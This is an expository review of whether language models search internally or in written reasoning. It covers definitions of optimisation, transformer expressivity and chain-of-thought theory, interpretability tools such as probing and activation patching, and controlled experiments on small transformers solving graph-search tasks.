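# Search in language models: what next-token pretraining yields and what reinforcement learning adds

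## What counts as search, and how language models are trained

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. In computer science, search means solving a problem by generating candidate solutions, evaluating them, and choosing among them based on the evaluations. A chess engine searches when it examines thousands of positions before making one move. The idea is nearly as old as artificial intelligence, and Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, is subtitled "Symbols and Search".

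Search is not an explicit part of the standard recipe for training a language model. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, produces a *base model*. Developers often then train the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that pass an automatic correctness check. This produces a *reasoning model*, which writes a long stretch of working (its *chain of thought*) before it answers. A common claim is that prediction alone gives a model no search and that reinforcement learning restores it. Whether that is true may depend on what counts as search and where one looks for it.

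### How a model gets from text to the next token

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. To get a prediction, a computer runs the tokens of a text once through all the layers of the network, and this single run is a *forward pass*. Nearly all current language models share one architecture, the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe its layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream, which holds a long list of numbers for each token position. Each layer adds to the stream twice. Its attention step moves information between positions, so that the numbers at the word "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" stands for. Its other step, a small network called an MLP, transforms the numbers at each position separately. With h for the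 stream and ℓ for the layer:

h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attention(h_{ℓ−1}), and then h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP(h′_ℓ)

The numbers that a given text produces inside the network are its *activations*. After the last layer, the network converts the numbers at the final position into one score for each token v in the vocabulary, the logit z_v, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

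A decoding strategy then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token, and sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The computer appends the token to the text, runs the network again, and repeats this until the answer is complete. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out that this process limits how much work can happen in sequence. Within one pass, information only moves up the layers, so the number of layers caps the number of sequential steps. The next pass can build on tokens the model has already written, because they re-enter at the bottom layer.

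Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, θ, to lower the *next-token loss* over the training texts:

L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Each term is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. It is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Each term depends only on that probability, not on how the network computed it. Reinforcement learning instead maximises the expected reward E[r(x, y)], where y is a whole answer the model writes to a problem x, and r might be 1 if the answer passes a check and 0 if it fails. Training then uses a score for the tokens the model wrote, without supplying the tokens it should have written.

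### One small problem, solved four ways

A map has six places, A to F, with one-way roads A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and E→F. The task is to get from A to F. The road through B ends at D, which has no exit, so the only route is A, C, E, F and the right first move is C. A language model that receives the list of roads as text could approach the task in several ways.

The model could have memorized the answer. If this map appeared often enough in the training texts, the weights may simply link it to "C". Such a model would fail if one road on the map were moved.

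A network could follow a greedy rule. Suppose the text also gives each place's straight-line distance to F: 2 for B, 4 for C, 1 for D and 3 for E. The rule "go to the neighbour nearest the goal" leads from A to B and then to D, where it stops. The rule fails on this map but would do well on many others, so a network might learn it.

The model could work out, for every place at once, which places can be reached from it. Saparov and colleagues, in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), found this method in small transformers trained on graph problems. One layer stores, for each place, the set of places one step away: {B, C} for A, {D} for B, {E} for C, {F} for E, and nothing for D or F. The next layer merges each place's set with the sets of the places in it, so C now has {E, F} while B still has only {D}. F is in C's set, so the output is C. Each further merge doubles the distance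 covered. Ma and Sojoudi, in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), prove that a transformer with k layers, for any k ≥ 3, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead by this kind of doubling. Four layers give three steps, exactly enough for this map, and ten layers give 129.

The model could instead write out the search. In Ma and Sojoudi's description, depth-first search moves from the current place to an unvisited child and marks it as visited. When no unvisited child remains, it backs up to the parent and tries another branch. It stops at the target, or back at the start once every branch has failed. On the six places, the written trace runs A, B, D, B, A, C, E, F. Each forward pass only has to find an unvisited child or, if there is none, the parent, so no single pass has to establish that the road through B doesn't lead to the target. The text records where the search has been.

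### Rival definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition was written for an argument about AI safety, and much of the later discussion responds to it. The paper's example of a non-optimiser is a bottle cap, which keeps water in very well but runs no algorithm. The person who designed it did all the searching. Because the definition depends on the internal algorithm, nobody can identify an optimiser from its answers alone. The network with the memorised answer and the network with the reachable sets both output "C" on the six-place map, but only the second could count as an optimiser.

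Abram Demski's reply, *Selection vs Control*, divides optimisation into two kinds. A *selection* process can construct any option in its space, get feedback on it, and discard it for another, and only the final output counts. A *control* process has only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, steers by what its sensors register and cannot fly the same approach twice to compare the results. Demski reads Hubinger and colleagues as counting selection but excluding control, even some quite powerful forms of it, such as what plants do. One kind of process can also contain the other. A chess program is a controller because it plays each game only once, but it contains a selection process that tries thousands of moves it never plays.

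Demski looks for a sharp line between selection and control and does not find one. The quality of feedback doesn't separate them, since chess programs select using rough estimates, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. His best attempt distinguishes processes where only the end result matters from those where every step counts, but natural selection is a counterexample to that too, and he says he remains somewhat confused. Even so, the distinction is useful for language models. A chain of thought is usually like planning a route on paper, where wrong turns do no harm as long as the final route is right. But if every step an agent writes sends an email or deletes a file, its mistakes have immediate effects, as wrong turns do for someone already walking the route.

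Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two ways of solving problems. *Direct optimisation* computes a solution when a problem arrives, as a chess program does when it uses the rules to build a tree of moves from the current position, which takes a great deal of computation. *Amortised optimisation* learns a mapping from problems to solutions beforehand, using many solved examples (millions of games, in the case of chess), so that a new problem takes only one run of the mapping. The strongest game-playing systems combine the two. In AlphaGo, a learned mapping suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a tree search uses both to choose a move.

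On this account, essentially all supervised learning is amortised, including next-token prediction. Base models might still search, because the learned mapping might contain a direct optimiser. Millidge tentatively thinks a powerful direct optimiser would be hard to fit into a single pass of fixed length with no loops or branching, but allows that one could form across several passes, with tokens carrying results from one pass to the next.

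One could also widen the definition to include binary search, which discards half the space at each step without scoring individual options, and gradient descent, which repeatedly modifies a single option. A definition that covers both, as well as human planning, would be roughly a process that starts with a set of actions, outcomes or intermediate points, repeatedly turns it into new sets, and ends with one choice. This describes every search, but it also describes many other processes and gives researchers no idea what to look for in a network's activations. Still, there is a reason to want a broad definition. NicholasKees and janus observe that people often search over constraints instead of solutions, as when a chess player looks for threats to meet before considering any move. If a network did the same, an experiment that looked for candidate moves would find none.

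In the narrower sense from the opening paragraph, search requires what the clear cases share: several candidates, an evaluation, and a choice based on that evaluation. This definition classifies the four ways of crossing the map as follows.

| Way of getting to F | Optimiser in Hubinger's sense? | Selection or control? | Direct or amortised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | No | Neither, a fixed response | Amortised |
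| Greedy rule | Barely: it compares two neighbours, one step deep | Control, with a tiny selection at each step | Direct, but aimed at distance instead of arrival |
| Parallel reachability | Yes, if computing all the sets together counts as searching | Selection | Direct, inside a learned mapping |
| Written depth-first search | Yes, if the text counts as part of the system | Selection, while only the final route matters | Direct, spread over many passes |

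People disagree about both "ifs". Parallel reachability computes sets without regard to the goal and uses the goal only at the end. It never builds a route and scores it, so a purist could call it bookkeeping. But it does compare B with C by whether each leads to F, on a map the network may never have seen, and that seems enough to count as search. Whether the written trace counts as *internal* search depends on where the definition sets the system's boundary, because a model's own text is outside the network but part of the process that produces the answer.

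### Three awkward cases

A thermostat has an explicit target, the temperature set on its dial, and acts to reach it, but it does not search. It compares the room's temperature with the target and never compares two possible actions by their results. Even if switching "on" or "off" counts as a choice, the thermostat makes it by evaluating a single temperature reading.

Alex Flint, quoted by NicholasKees and janus, defines optimisation by behaviour: an optimising system moves predictably towards a small set of target states from many starting points, despite disturbances. An image classifier comes close to fitting this definition, because it takes any of a vast number of possible pictures and narrows it down, layer by layer, to a single label. But few people would say that the classifier searches, since it applies a good mapping that training found. Hubinger and colleagues hold that such networks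 are in general not optimisers.

The softmax over the vocabulary should not count as search either, though it is harder to dismiss. It gives every candidate token a number, and greedy decoding takes the largest. But if this were search, every language model would search at every token, as would every image classifier, and the question about pretraining would be settled by definition. The stronger reason to exclude it is that in a search the evaluation is separate from the candidates, so one can keep the roads and change the destination. A logit both proposes a token and scores it. On the six-place map, the logit for "C" is highest whether it comes from memory or from reachable sets. Any search happened before the softmax, which only reads off the result.

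Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, takes a broader view of search and treats decoding strategies as implicitly defining a local search policy over tokens. This description fits beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and drops the less probable ones. But the decoding program does this searching outside the network, using probability as its objective.

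### Four places where search can happen

Training is itself a search, or close to one. Gradient descent moves through possible weights towards a lower loss, so Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers. Reinforcement learning adds a more literal kind of search, because it samples answers, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Neither fact shows that the finished model searches, since a search through weights produced both the memorised "C" and the reachable sets.

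*In-pass search* takes place in the activations during a single forward pass, and none of its steps are written out. Parallel reachability is the standard example.

*Written search* takes place in the tokens a model generates, with attempts, checks and retries in the text. Sharon calls chain of thought linear and non-backtracking, meaning that the model commits to each step once it is written. That fits a trace that gives A, C, E, F in one go, but not one that goes to D and comes back. To produce the first trace, Saparov and colleagues note, the model may have to search within the forward pass to avoid the wrong turn at A. The definition of written search does not require reinforcement learning. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) discusses models that learned under the ordinary next-token loss from searches written as one stream of text, including dead ends.

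*External search* needs a separate program. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes a control algorithm that calls the model with a different prompt each time, follows one line of reasoning to its end, then backtracks and tries an alternative. In Sharon's terms, the program keeps the list of open possibilities and selects which to expand, while the model proposes next steps and may estimate how promising they are. On the map, such a program would prompt the model for the places reachable from A, store B and C, follow B to D, find no exit, and turn to C. The system would still reach F even if the model were purely greedy, so the system's success rate reveals little about the model.

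*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) points out that developers can also feed good reasoning paths from an external search back into training. The model may then directly produce what the external program had to search for. An observer who sees only the improved answers cannot tell whether the model learned to search or learned the results.

### Looking inside a network

Researchers can at least read the text of a written search, but for in-pass search they rely mainly on two tools. The first, a *probe*, is a small classifier trained to read information off a network's activations, for instance whether F is in C's set. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues list what can go wrong: the information may be left over from earlier processing and not read by any later layer, the probe may have learned to detect something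 correlated with the information, or a probe with enough capacity may be doing the computation itself. Ravichander and colleagues, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), recovered linguistic properties from models that could not have used those properties for their task. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) documents a further problem with reasoning text. Just before a model mentions one of the possible answers, a probe for the final answer may be detecting the answer that is about to appear in the text, in which case its high score does not show that the model has settled on a choice.

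*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in particular activations. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting some of its activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", those activations carry the landmark and the network uses them. Putting activations from a working run into a corrupted one shows whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a working run shows whether the behaviour needs them. A null result is not conclusive, because networks sometimes contain backup components that take over when the usual ones fail. Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation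 Patching in Language Models* (2023), also found that different ways of patching and measuring can lead to different interpretations.

Probing and patching can give different results on the same network. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets and trained probes to read the coming rhyme word at the line break. The probes did well in the largest model of each of three families, but patching at the line break redirected the rhyme in only one of the models tested, Gemma-3-27B. In the others, the information was present at the line break but had almost no effect from that position.

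### Three tests

The working definition gives three questions to ask of any system, wherever in it the search is supposed to happen. Does the system represent several candidates, either together or in turn? Does it evaluate them? If we change only the evaluation, does the choice change to match?

In the network with the reachable sets, a researcher would look for a set for B and a set for C, then for a signal that marks which of them contains the goal. Answering the last question requires an intervention. If the researcher replaces the activations that represent the goal F with those for D, the output should change from C to B. Deleting F from C's set should also remove the preference for C. A network that memorised the answer has no sets to edit, and given a new goal it would repeat its old answer or produce a nonsensical one.

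A system counts as searching only if the answer to all three questions is yes. A thermostat passes the third, because turning its dial changes what it does, but fails the other two. The softmax fails the third, because any change to its scores is already a change to its output. The greedy rule passes all three on a small scale, since swapping the distances of B and C swaps its choice. Any positive finding must therefore state its depth, meaning how many steps ahead the candidates reach.

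Planning is a weaker condition than search. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) say that a model plans for a later word when an internal feature promotes that word in advance, and when suppressing the feature changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the planned word from the output. A model could meet these conditions by representing a single rhyme and steering towards it, so it could plan without searching among alternatives.

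When looking for search inside a network, a negative result is harder to trust than a positive one. NicholasKees and janus warn that an experiment nearly always tests something narrower than the hypothesis behind it. A linear probe that finds no candidates rules out only candidates in a form it can read. Written search is easier to inspect, but positive results are harder to trust there, because a model can produce "wait, let me try another way" merely as a turn of phrase. One way to check is to change the line that reports D as a dead end so that it reports a road from D to F, and see whether the rest of the trace still goes back to A.

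## What theory says a next-token predictor can and should learn

A transformer may be able to represent a search procedure that its training would never lead it to learn. Theory about base models therefore has to cover both what the architecture can compute and which of those computations gradient descent on next-token prediction would produce. Researchers have proved a good deal about what transformers can compute, but they have mostly informal arguments about what training produces, plus a few theorems about very small networks.

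### Why prediction might select for search

The argument that a next-token predictor should learn to search has three premises: text records the results of people's searches, reproducing those searches helps the model predict the results, and a search procedure takes less space to store than a table of its answers.

The first premise is true of some text. Somebody tried other things before arriving at a published proof, a chess game in a newspaper column or a working program. But such texts usually omit those attempts, and most tokens in most documents don't depend on search at all. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a search, and that doing the search would raise the model's probability for that token from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token would drop from 2.3 to 0.1, but the average loss would drop by only about 0.002. A large model might still learn to make a gain of that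 size, though probably after it has exhausted many easier ones.

Hubinger and colleagues support the second premise by arguing that the people who write the text often act as optimisers. A system that predicts them well may therefore need to reason about optimisation, and it could reuse the same machinery to do its own optimisation. Predicting someone's decision might even require running a process similar to that person's judgement.

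A next-token predictor is trained to match what people wrote, which is often not the best answer. To predict the games of weak chess players, a network must model their habits, including their blunders. Searching for the best move would help only if the network also modelled how weak players depart from it. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* argues more generally that extra computation brings an amortised model closer to the distribution of solutions in its data, which need not contain the true solution. The loss also adds only a small penalty at the points where search matters. On the six-place map, a network that cannot tell whether the route goes through B or C can give each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Once the text shows that the route went through C, the remaining places are easy to predict.

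The third premise is about compression. Hubinger and colleagues consider training that favours short descriptions, where the task is to get through a single long maze. A list of every turn is long and a general procedure for solving mazes is short, so training might produce a solver for all mazes after showing the network only one. In the six-place example, there are 30 possible one-way roads and so 2^30 different maps, just over a billion. A table of first moves needs an entry for each map, while a search procedure needs only a few lines of code.

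But the realistic alternative to search is a collection of heuristics, which can also be short. Hubinger and colleagues give tic-tac-toe as a task where simple rules play perfectly and search would add nothing. Search also fits in a few lines of code only if the language has loops. A program can define "find the neighbours" once and call it a hundred times, but a standard transformer shares no weights between layers, so layer 7 cannot call a subroutine that layer 3 has learned. A network that needs the subroutine at ten successive stages has to learn it ten times, unless it runs the same block of layers repeatedly. This objection is weaker against parallel methods, because each layer applies the same weights at every token position. A layer that merges reachable sets for one place can do so for a thousand places without extra weights.

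Search also takes time to run, and the time available in a forward pass is fixed. Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short descriptions to make search more likely and a preference for fast computation to make it less likely, since a network with little time does better with answers worked out during training. They also conjecture, in what they label speculation, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit of logic gates for a problem can be an optimiser in their sense.

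They put the trade-off into a toy model that measures optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the space of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) of them building a procedure that contributes x bits of search whenever a situation arises, and divide the rest among the N situations as ready-made heuristics. The best choice of x is then:

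x* = argmax_x [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

Take P = 1,000 bits and a procedure that takes 500 bits to build and contributes 10 bits to each situation. With 10 situations, heuristics alone supply 100 bits to each, while a mixture of the procedure and heuristics supplies 50 + 10 = 60. With 100 situations, heuristics alone supply 10 bits and the mixture 5 + 10 = 15. The two are equal at 50 situations. Text is extremely varied, which favours search on this model. But the model assumes that no heuristic helps in more than one situation, and many heuristics for language, such as rules of grammar, help in millions. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call several of the model's assumptions questionable.

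Gradient descent may fail to find a search procedure even when that procedure would lower the loss. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it needs a series of increasingly good networks leading to the procedure, and half of a complicated algorithm may be no better than none. Reachable sets look relatively easy to learn this way, since a network that computes what can be reached in two steps already predicts some routes better than one that computes only a single step. The compression argument makes it plausible that networks learn small, specialised pieces of search where many varied problems share a structure. It gives much weaker support to the idea that predicting ordinary text produces one general-purpose search procedure.

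### How much a single forward pass can compute

Theorists usually study a transformer's limits by comparing it with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates without loops. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. The most important class here is TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length and the depth, or longest chain of gates, stays constant. If its arithmetic keeps about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens, a transformer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof replaces each layer with a constant-depth circuit. Since the number of layers doesn't depend on the input, the depth of the whole circuit is also constant.

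A longer input therefore adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. If each step of a calculation depends on the result of the one before, and no shortcut exists, a long enough calculation will require more sequential steps than the network's layers can perform.

Whether shortcuts exist is partly an open question. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, but nobody has proved that the two differ. The claim that a fixed-depth transformer cannot decide whether a route exists on an arbitrarily large map depends on a conjecture of this kind. A few limits have been proved without such a conjecture. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with proving, in 2024, the first unconditional lower bounds for multi-layer transformers of the type used in language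 models.

All of these limits concern inputs of unbounded length. For inputs of realistic size, a fixed number of layers can go a long way, because a parallel method can double its reach at each stage. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, construct a transformer that computes B_ℓ(i, j), which is true if a path of at most 2^ℓ steps leads from i to j:

B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) is true if, for some place k, both B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are true.

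On the six-place map, B₀ contains the single roads, including A→C, C→E and E→F. B₁ adds the routes from A to E through C and from C to F through E. B₂ adds the route from A to F. Each doubling takes two layers, and the whole construction takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n places, so 32 layers are enough for 128 places and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion.

Those figures make the transformer look somewhat better than it is, because the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space. That is about two million tokens for 128 places, and far too many to be feasible for billions. The construction shows that depth need not be the bottleneck, but on large maps it requires more width than any real model could have. Doubling is probably close to the best possible rate. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformers to groups of computers that exchange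 messages in rounds, and researchers conjecture that such groups need about log n rounds to decide whether a sparse graph is connected.

Doubling does not seem to work for some problems. If every rule has the form "if a, then b", working out what follows is the same as finding a route on a map. If rules such as "if a and b, then c" are also allowed, the problem becomes P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in P to solve in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal note that even transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length cannot solve such problems, unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution. This matters for planning because real actions often have several preconditions at once, such as having both the tools and the key. A network that can search many steps ahead on a road map may manage far fewer steps in tasks with such actions.

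### Depth-first search in two layers

A network needs far fewer layers if it writes out its search. Ma and Sojoudi establish the minimum number of layers needed for depth-first search in the November 2026 paper that introduced the look-ahead formula discussed in the previous section. Their prompt lists each road as three tokens (its start, its end and a special marker), and the transformer must write the next place to visit at every step.

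One layer is not enough unless the network is very wide. To continue from C, the network must find the road that starts at C and read where it ends. But the token for the road's end, E, carries no information about the road's start until a layer copies that information there. A single layer therefore has to bring information about nearly the whole map to the position that makes the prediction. Ma and Sojoudi prove that on dense maps with N places this takes a *representation size* of order N². Representation size is the number of attention heads (the units that look things up in parallel within a layer) times the width times the numerical precision. The bound does not concern the number of weights or the running time.

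With two layers, a representation size of order N log N is enough. For a thousand places, that is about ten thousand instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. The first layer copies each road's start onto the token for its end. In the second layer, one head gives a score of about c₁ to every child of the current place and cancels the score of any child already in the trace. Another head gives the parent a lower score, c₂. Unvisited children therefore rank above the parent, which reproduces the depth-first rule.

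Suppose the network has gone from A to B and on to D. No road leaves D, so the forward head contributes nothing and the parent, B, has the highest score. At B, the only child is D, whose score cancels because D is already in the trace, so the network returns to A. There B's score cancels for the same reason, leaving C with the highest score. The network makes all these choices without considering the destination, F, which it recognises only on arrival.

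More layers let the network check ahead before it commits to a move. After the first layer has prepared the records, the second collects the places one step away, and each of the next k − 3 layers doubles that radius. The last layer checks whether the destination lies within the radius of any unvisited child. Counting the move to the child as one more step gives the look-ahead horizon of 1 + 2^(k−3):

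| Layers, k | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, in steps | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 33 | 65 | 129 |

This is a yes-or-no test, so if several children lead to the destination within the horizon, the network takes the first in a fixed order, which may not be the one nearest the destination. If none does, it falls back on ordinary depth-first search. With six layers and a destination twenty steps away, the network initially has no more guidance than the two-layer version, and Ma and Sojoudi do not claim that this look-ahead speeds up the worst case. Their construction also lets every token attend to every other. In a standard language model, tokens attend only to earlier ones, so the representation of a road cannot include information about roads listed after it.

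### What prediction selects, from finished routes and from search traces

So far these results concern what suitable weights could do. Two theorems about training show how much the outcome depends on the text.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, study next-token training on finished routes. Each training example gives a start, a destination and a valid route between them, all on one fixed map that the network never sees as a whole. They first prove that a transformer with one layer and one head could store everything it needs: which places are neighbours, and which places lead to which destinations. They then analyse gradient descent in a simplified version of that network, where the probability of moving from place i to place k on the way to destination j is

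p(k | i, j) ∝ exp(W^M[i, k] + W^V[j, k])

The first weight can store whether a road runs from i to k, and the second, W^V[j, k], can store whether k leads to j. Training keeps lowering W^V[j, k] if no example with destination j moves to k. So the network learns that a place leads to a destination only when some training route shows it, and does not work this out by joining two routes together.

Suppose the training examples include the routes A, C, E and A, B, D, and also the single road from E to F. The first route and the road together show that C leads to F. But no training route to F passes through C or B, so training pushes both weights down, and at A the network has no basis for preferring C. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in full transformers, whose accuracy dropped markedly when the start and destination were connected only by joining pieces of different training routes.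 The networks had the capacity to represent these connections, but training on next-token prediction did not teach them. Part of the reason is that the training predicts only one token ahead. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that an extra loss term for the token after next lets a network combine a known road with a known route.

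Ma and Sojoudi get a much better result by training a two-layer network on search traces with ordinary next-token loss. Their examples all use one small map with relabelled places, in which a short road leads to a hub with several dead ends. Each trace visits every dead end, returning to the hub after each one, and then goes back along the road. They prove that under gradient flow, which idealises gradient descent as having infinitely small steps, the network learns to explore and backtrack on every map with the same number of places. In simulations of this idealised training with 16 places, the network eventually gave correct moves in all 64,325 test positions, drawn from 300 random maps.

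This proves that next-token prediction can teach a search algorithm, but not that it will do so on ordinary text. The training text consisted of complete searches, including every wrong turn and return, and the prompt supplied the whole map. Ma and Sojoudi also fixed the first layer and parts of the second in advance, and chose the starting weights carefully. Textbook proofs resemble the finished routes in *ALPINE* far more than they resemble these traces. Some text records failed attempts, such as debugging threads, transcripts of people thinking aloud and annotated chess games, but nobody has a theorem about training on a mixture of text in which such records are rare.

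### What writing intermediate tokens adds

A written trace also allows a transformer to solve problems that it could not solve in one pass, because the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the text instead of being capped by the number of layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of constant depth that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. They also trained transformers on problems that theorists believe to be inherently serial, such as composing a long list of permutations. Shallow transformers solved these problems when they wrote intermediate steps, while those that didn't write steps needed many layers or failed.

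Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, relate the number of written steps, t(n), to the running time of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), up to logarithmic factors on the right

The left side means that a transformer can imitate t steps of the machine by writing t tokens. Each token records one step, including the symbol written and the direction the machine moved along its tape, so the text acts as the machine's memory. To find the symbol the machine reads next, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the current tape position. It then attends to the most recent token that records a write at that position and retrieves the symbol. The construction assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified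 normalisation step.

Combined with the results on circuits, this gives a scale of power:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every problem that needs one reading of the input and a fixed number of memory states, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

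*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that raising the number of chain-of-thought steps from r to r^(1+ε) always makes more problems solvable, for any r of at least n and any ε above zero. For example, some problems can be solved with n^1.01 steps but not with n.

Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can decide whether a route exists on a map of any size by writing out a number of steps quadratic in the input size. Their later construction solves the same problem with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically, so where a parallel method exists, depth can grow much more slowly than the number of written steps. P-complete problems seem to have no such method, and for them only written steps work. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* reports a matching pattern in language models, where written steps improved results only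 on benchmarks built on P-complete problems. However, polynomially many steps can solve only problems in P. Many scheduling and planning puzzles are NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, their worst cases need more than polynomially many steps.

All of these theorems assume weights that produce the right intermediate tokens, and pretraining does little to select for such weights. During pretraining, the tokens before each prediction come from human text, so the loss never depends on what the model itself would have written. Training can shape the activations at one position to help with later predictions, because later positions attend to them, but it doesn't reward the model for writing a token that would help later. Hubinger and colleagues expect a system that can save and recall intermediate results to be more likely to learn search, because it has more time to finish its computation. A base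 model can use its own output as this kind of memory, but pretraining trains it to write what people would write, and people mostly write down the route they ended up taking. Reinforcement learning scores answers that depend on the model's own tokens, so it can reward a trace that goes to D, comes back and then finds F.

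## Controlled experiments with small transformers

It is hard to tell whether a network trained on ordinary text solves problems by search, because nobody knows which problems and answers were in its training data. Some researchers avoid this by generating all the training data themselves. They can then make every test problem new, remove shortcuts that give the right answer without search, and set how many steps ahead the network has to look. The networks are also small enough for researchers to study their internal computations after training.

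### A network that learned to search

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues trained transformers that had six layers and represented each token with only 16 numbers. Each example listed the one-way roads on a map without loops, named a start and a goal, and asked for the next place on a route between them. They generated new examples throughout training, 883 million in all, on maps of up to 41 places. They measured difficulty by *look-ahead*, roughly the number of steps a network must follow before it can tell the right road from the wrong ones. The six-place map has a look-ahead of two, because the road through B ends after two steps.

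The networks differed only in their training graphs. When the graphs were random, most problems had a look-ahead of one or two, and longer look-aheads were exponentially rarer. The network trained on these graphs did badly even at look-aheads that occurred in training, such as five. The researchers trained another network on graphs where every look-ahead was equally common and heuristics gave no advantage. This network was almost perfect on every kind of test graph. When they capped the training look-ahead at 12, the network could solve problems with look-aheads of 13 and 14 but no longer ones.

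To find the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues disrupted one attention link at a time and noted which disruptions weakened the correct answer. They then replaced each place name in the prompt with an unused one to see which places each important link depended on. Together, these results gave a diagram of how information reached the answer. For almost all problems, the trained network's diagram contained an unbroken chain of merges from start to goal, each joining two sets of reachable places, while an untrained network's diagrams had no such chain. Because the trained network had more layers than its training problems required, it often merged smaller sets than it could have. That would explain why it failed on long look-aheads that perfect doubling could have covered.

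This is good evidence of search within a single forward pass. The reachable sets represent the alternatives, the goal determines which one is chosen, and the disruptions show that the network uses the sets. But unlike a standard language model, this network could attend to later tokens, and every training example was a search problem. Ordinary text, where few tokens depend on search, probably resembles the random graphs more than the balanced ones.

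### Larger graphs, and connectivity without search

Search became harder to learn as the graphs grew. For each graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points, with 236 million examples per run. The share of runs that learned the training task fell almost to zero on the largest graphs. Adding parameters did not help. On graphs of 31 nodes, larger networks reached a plateau of mediocre performance sooner, but size had no clear effect on how long they took to leave it. A version with the one-way attention of standard language models had the same difficulty.

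Having the networks write out their steps did not remove the difficulty either. Three-layer networks could learn to continue the trace of a depth-first search, but they struggled more as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation overall. Splitting each step in two, so that the network first chose a visited node with an unexplored edge and then chose the edge, gave similar results. Ma and Sojoudi prove that two layers can run a depth-first search, so the networks were probably limited more by training than by capacity. Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger models, or training that moves from easy problems to hard ones, would do better.

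Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, tested networks that had to store the graph in their weights. The prompt contained only two place names, and a four-layer transformer had to answer whether a route led from one to the other. It learned from labelled pairs of places in a single graph, and other pairs were held back for testing. Accuracy was nearly perfect on a two-dimensional grid of 100 places, but only about 80% when the 100 places formed ten separate chains, where larger networks did no better. With 200 or more places in ten chains, accuracy came close to 100%, which Roy and Saparov attribute to the extra connected pairs in longer chains.

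Grids are easy because they have coordinates. If every road goes up or to the right, one place can be reached from another exactly when neither of its coordinates is smaller. A network that has learned the coordinates can answer by comparing two pairs of numbers, without considering any place in between. This is amortised optimisation, and it shows that a network can answer questions about routes correctly without searching. Roy and Saparov infer this use of coordinates from which graphs the networks learn, so the explanation is less certain than the algorithm that Saparov and colleagues extracted. Roy and Saparov's networks also saw only labelled pairs, whereas ordinary text usually states facts in sentences and in varying contexts.

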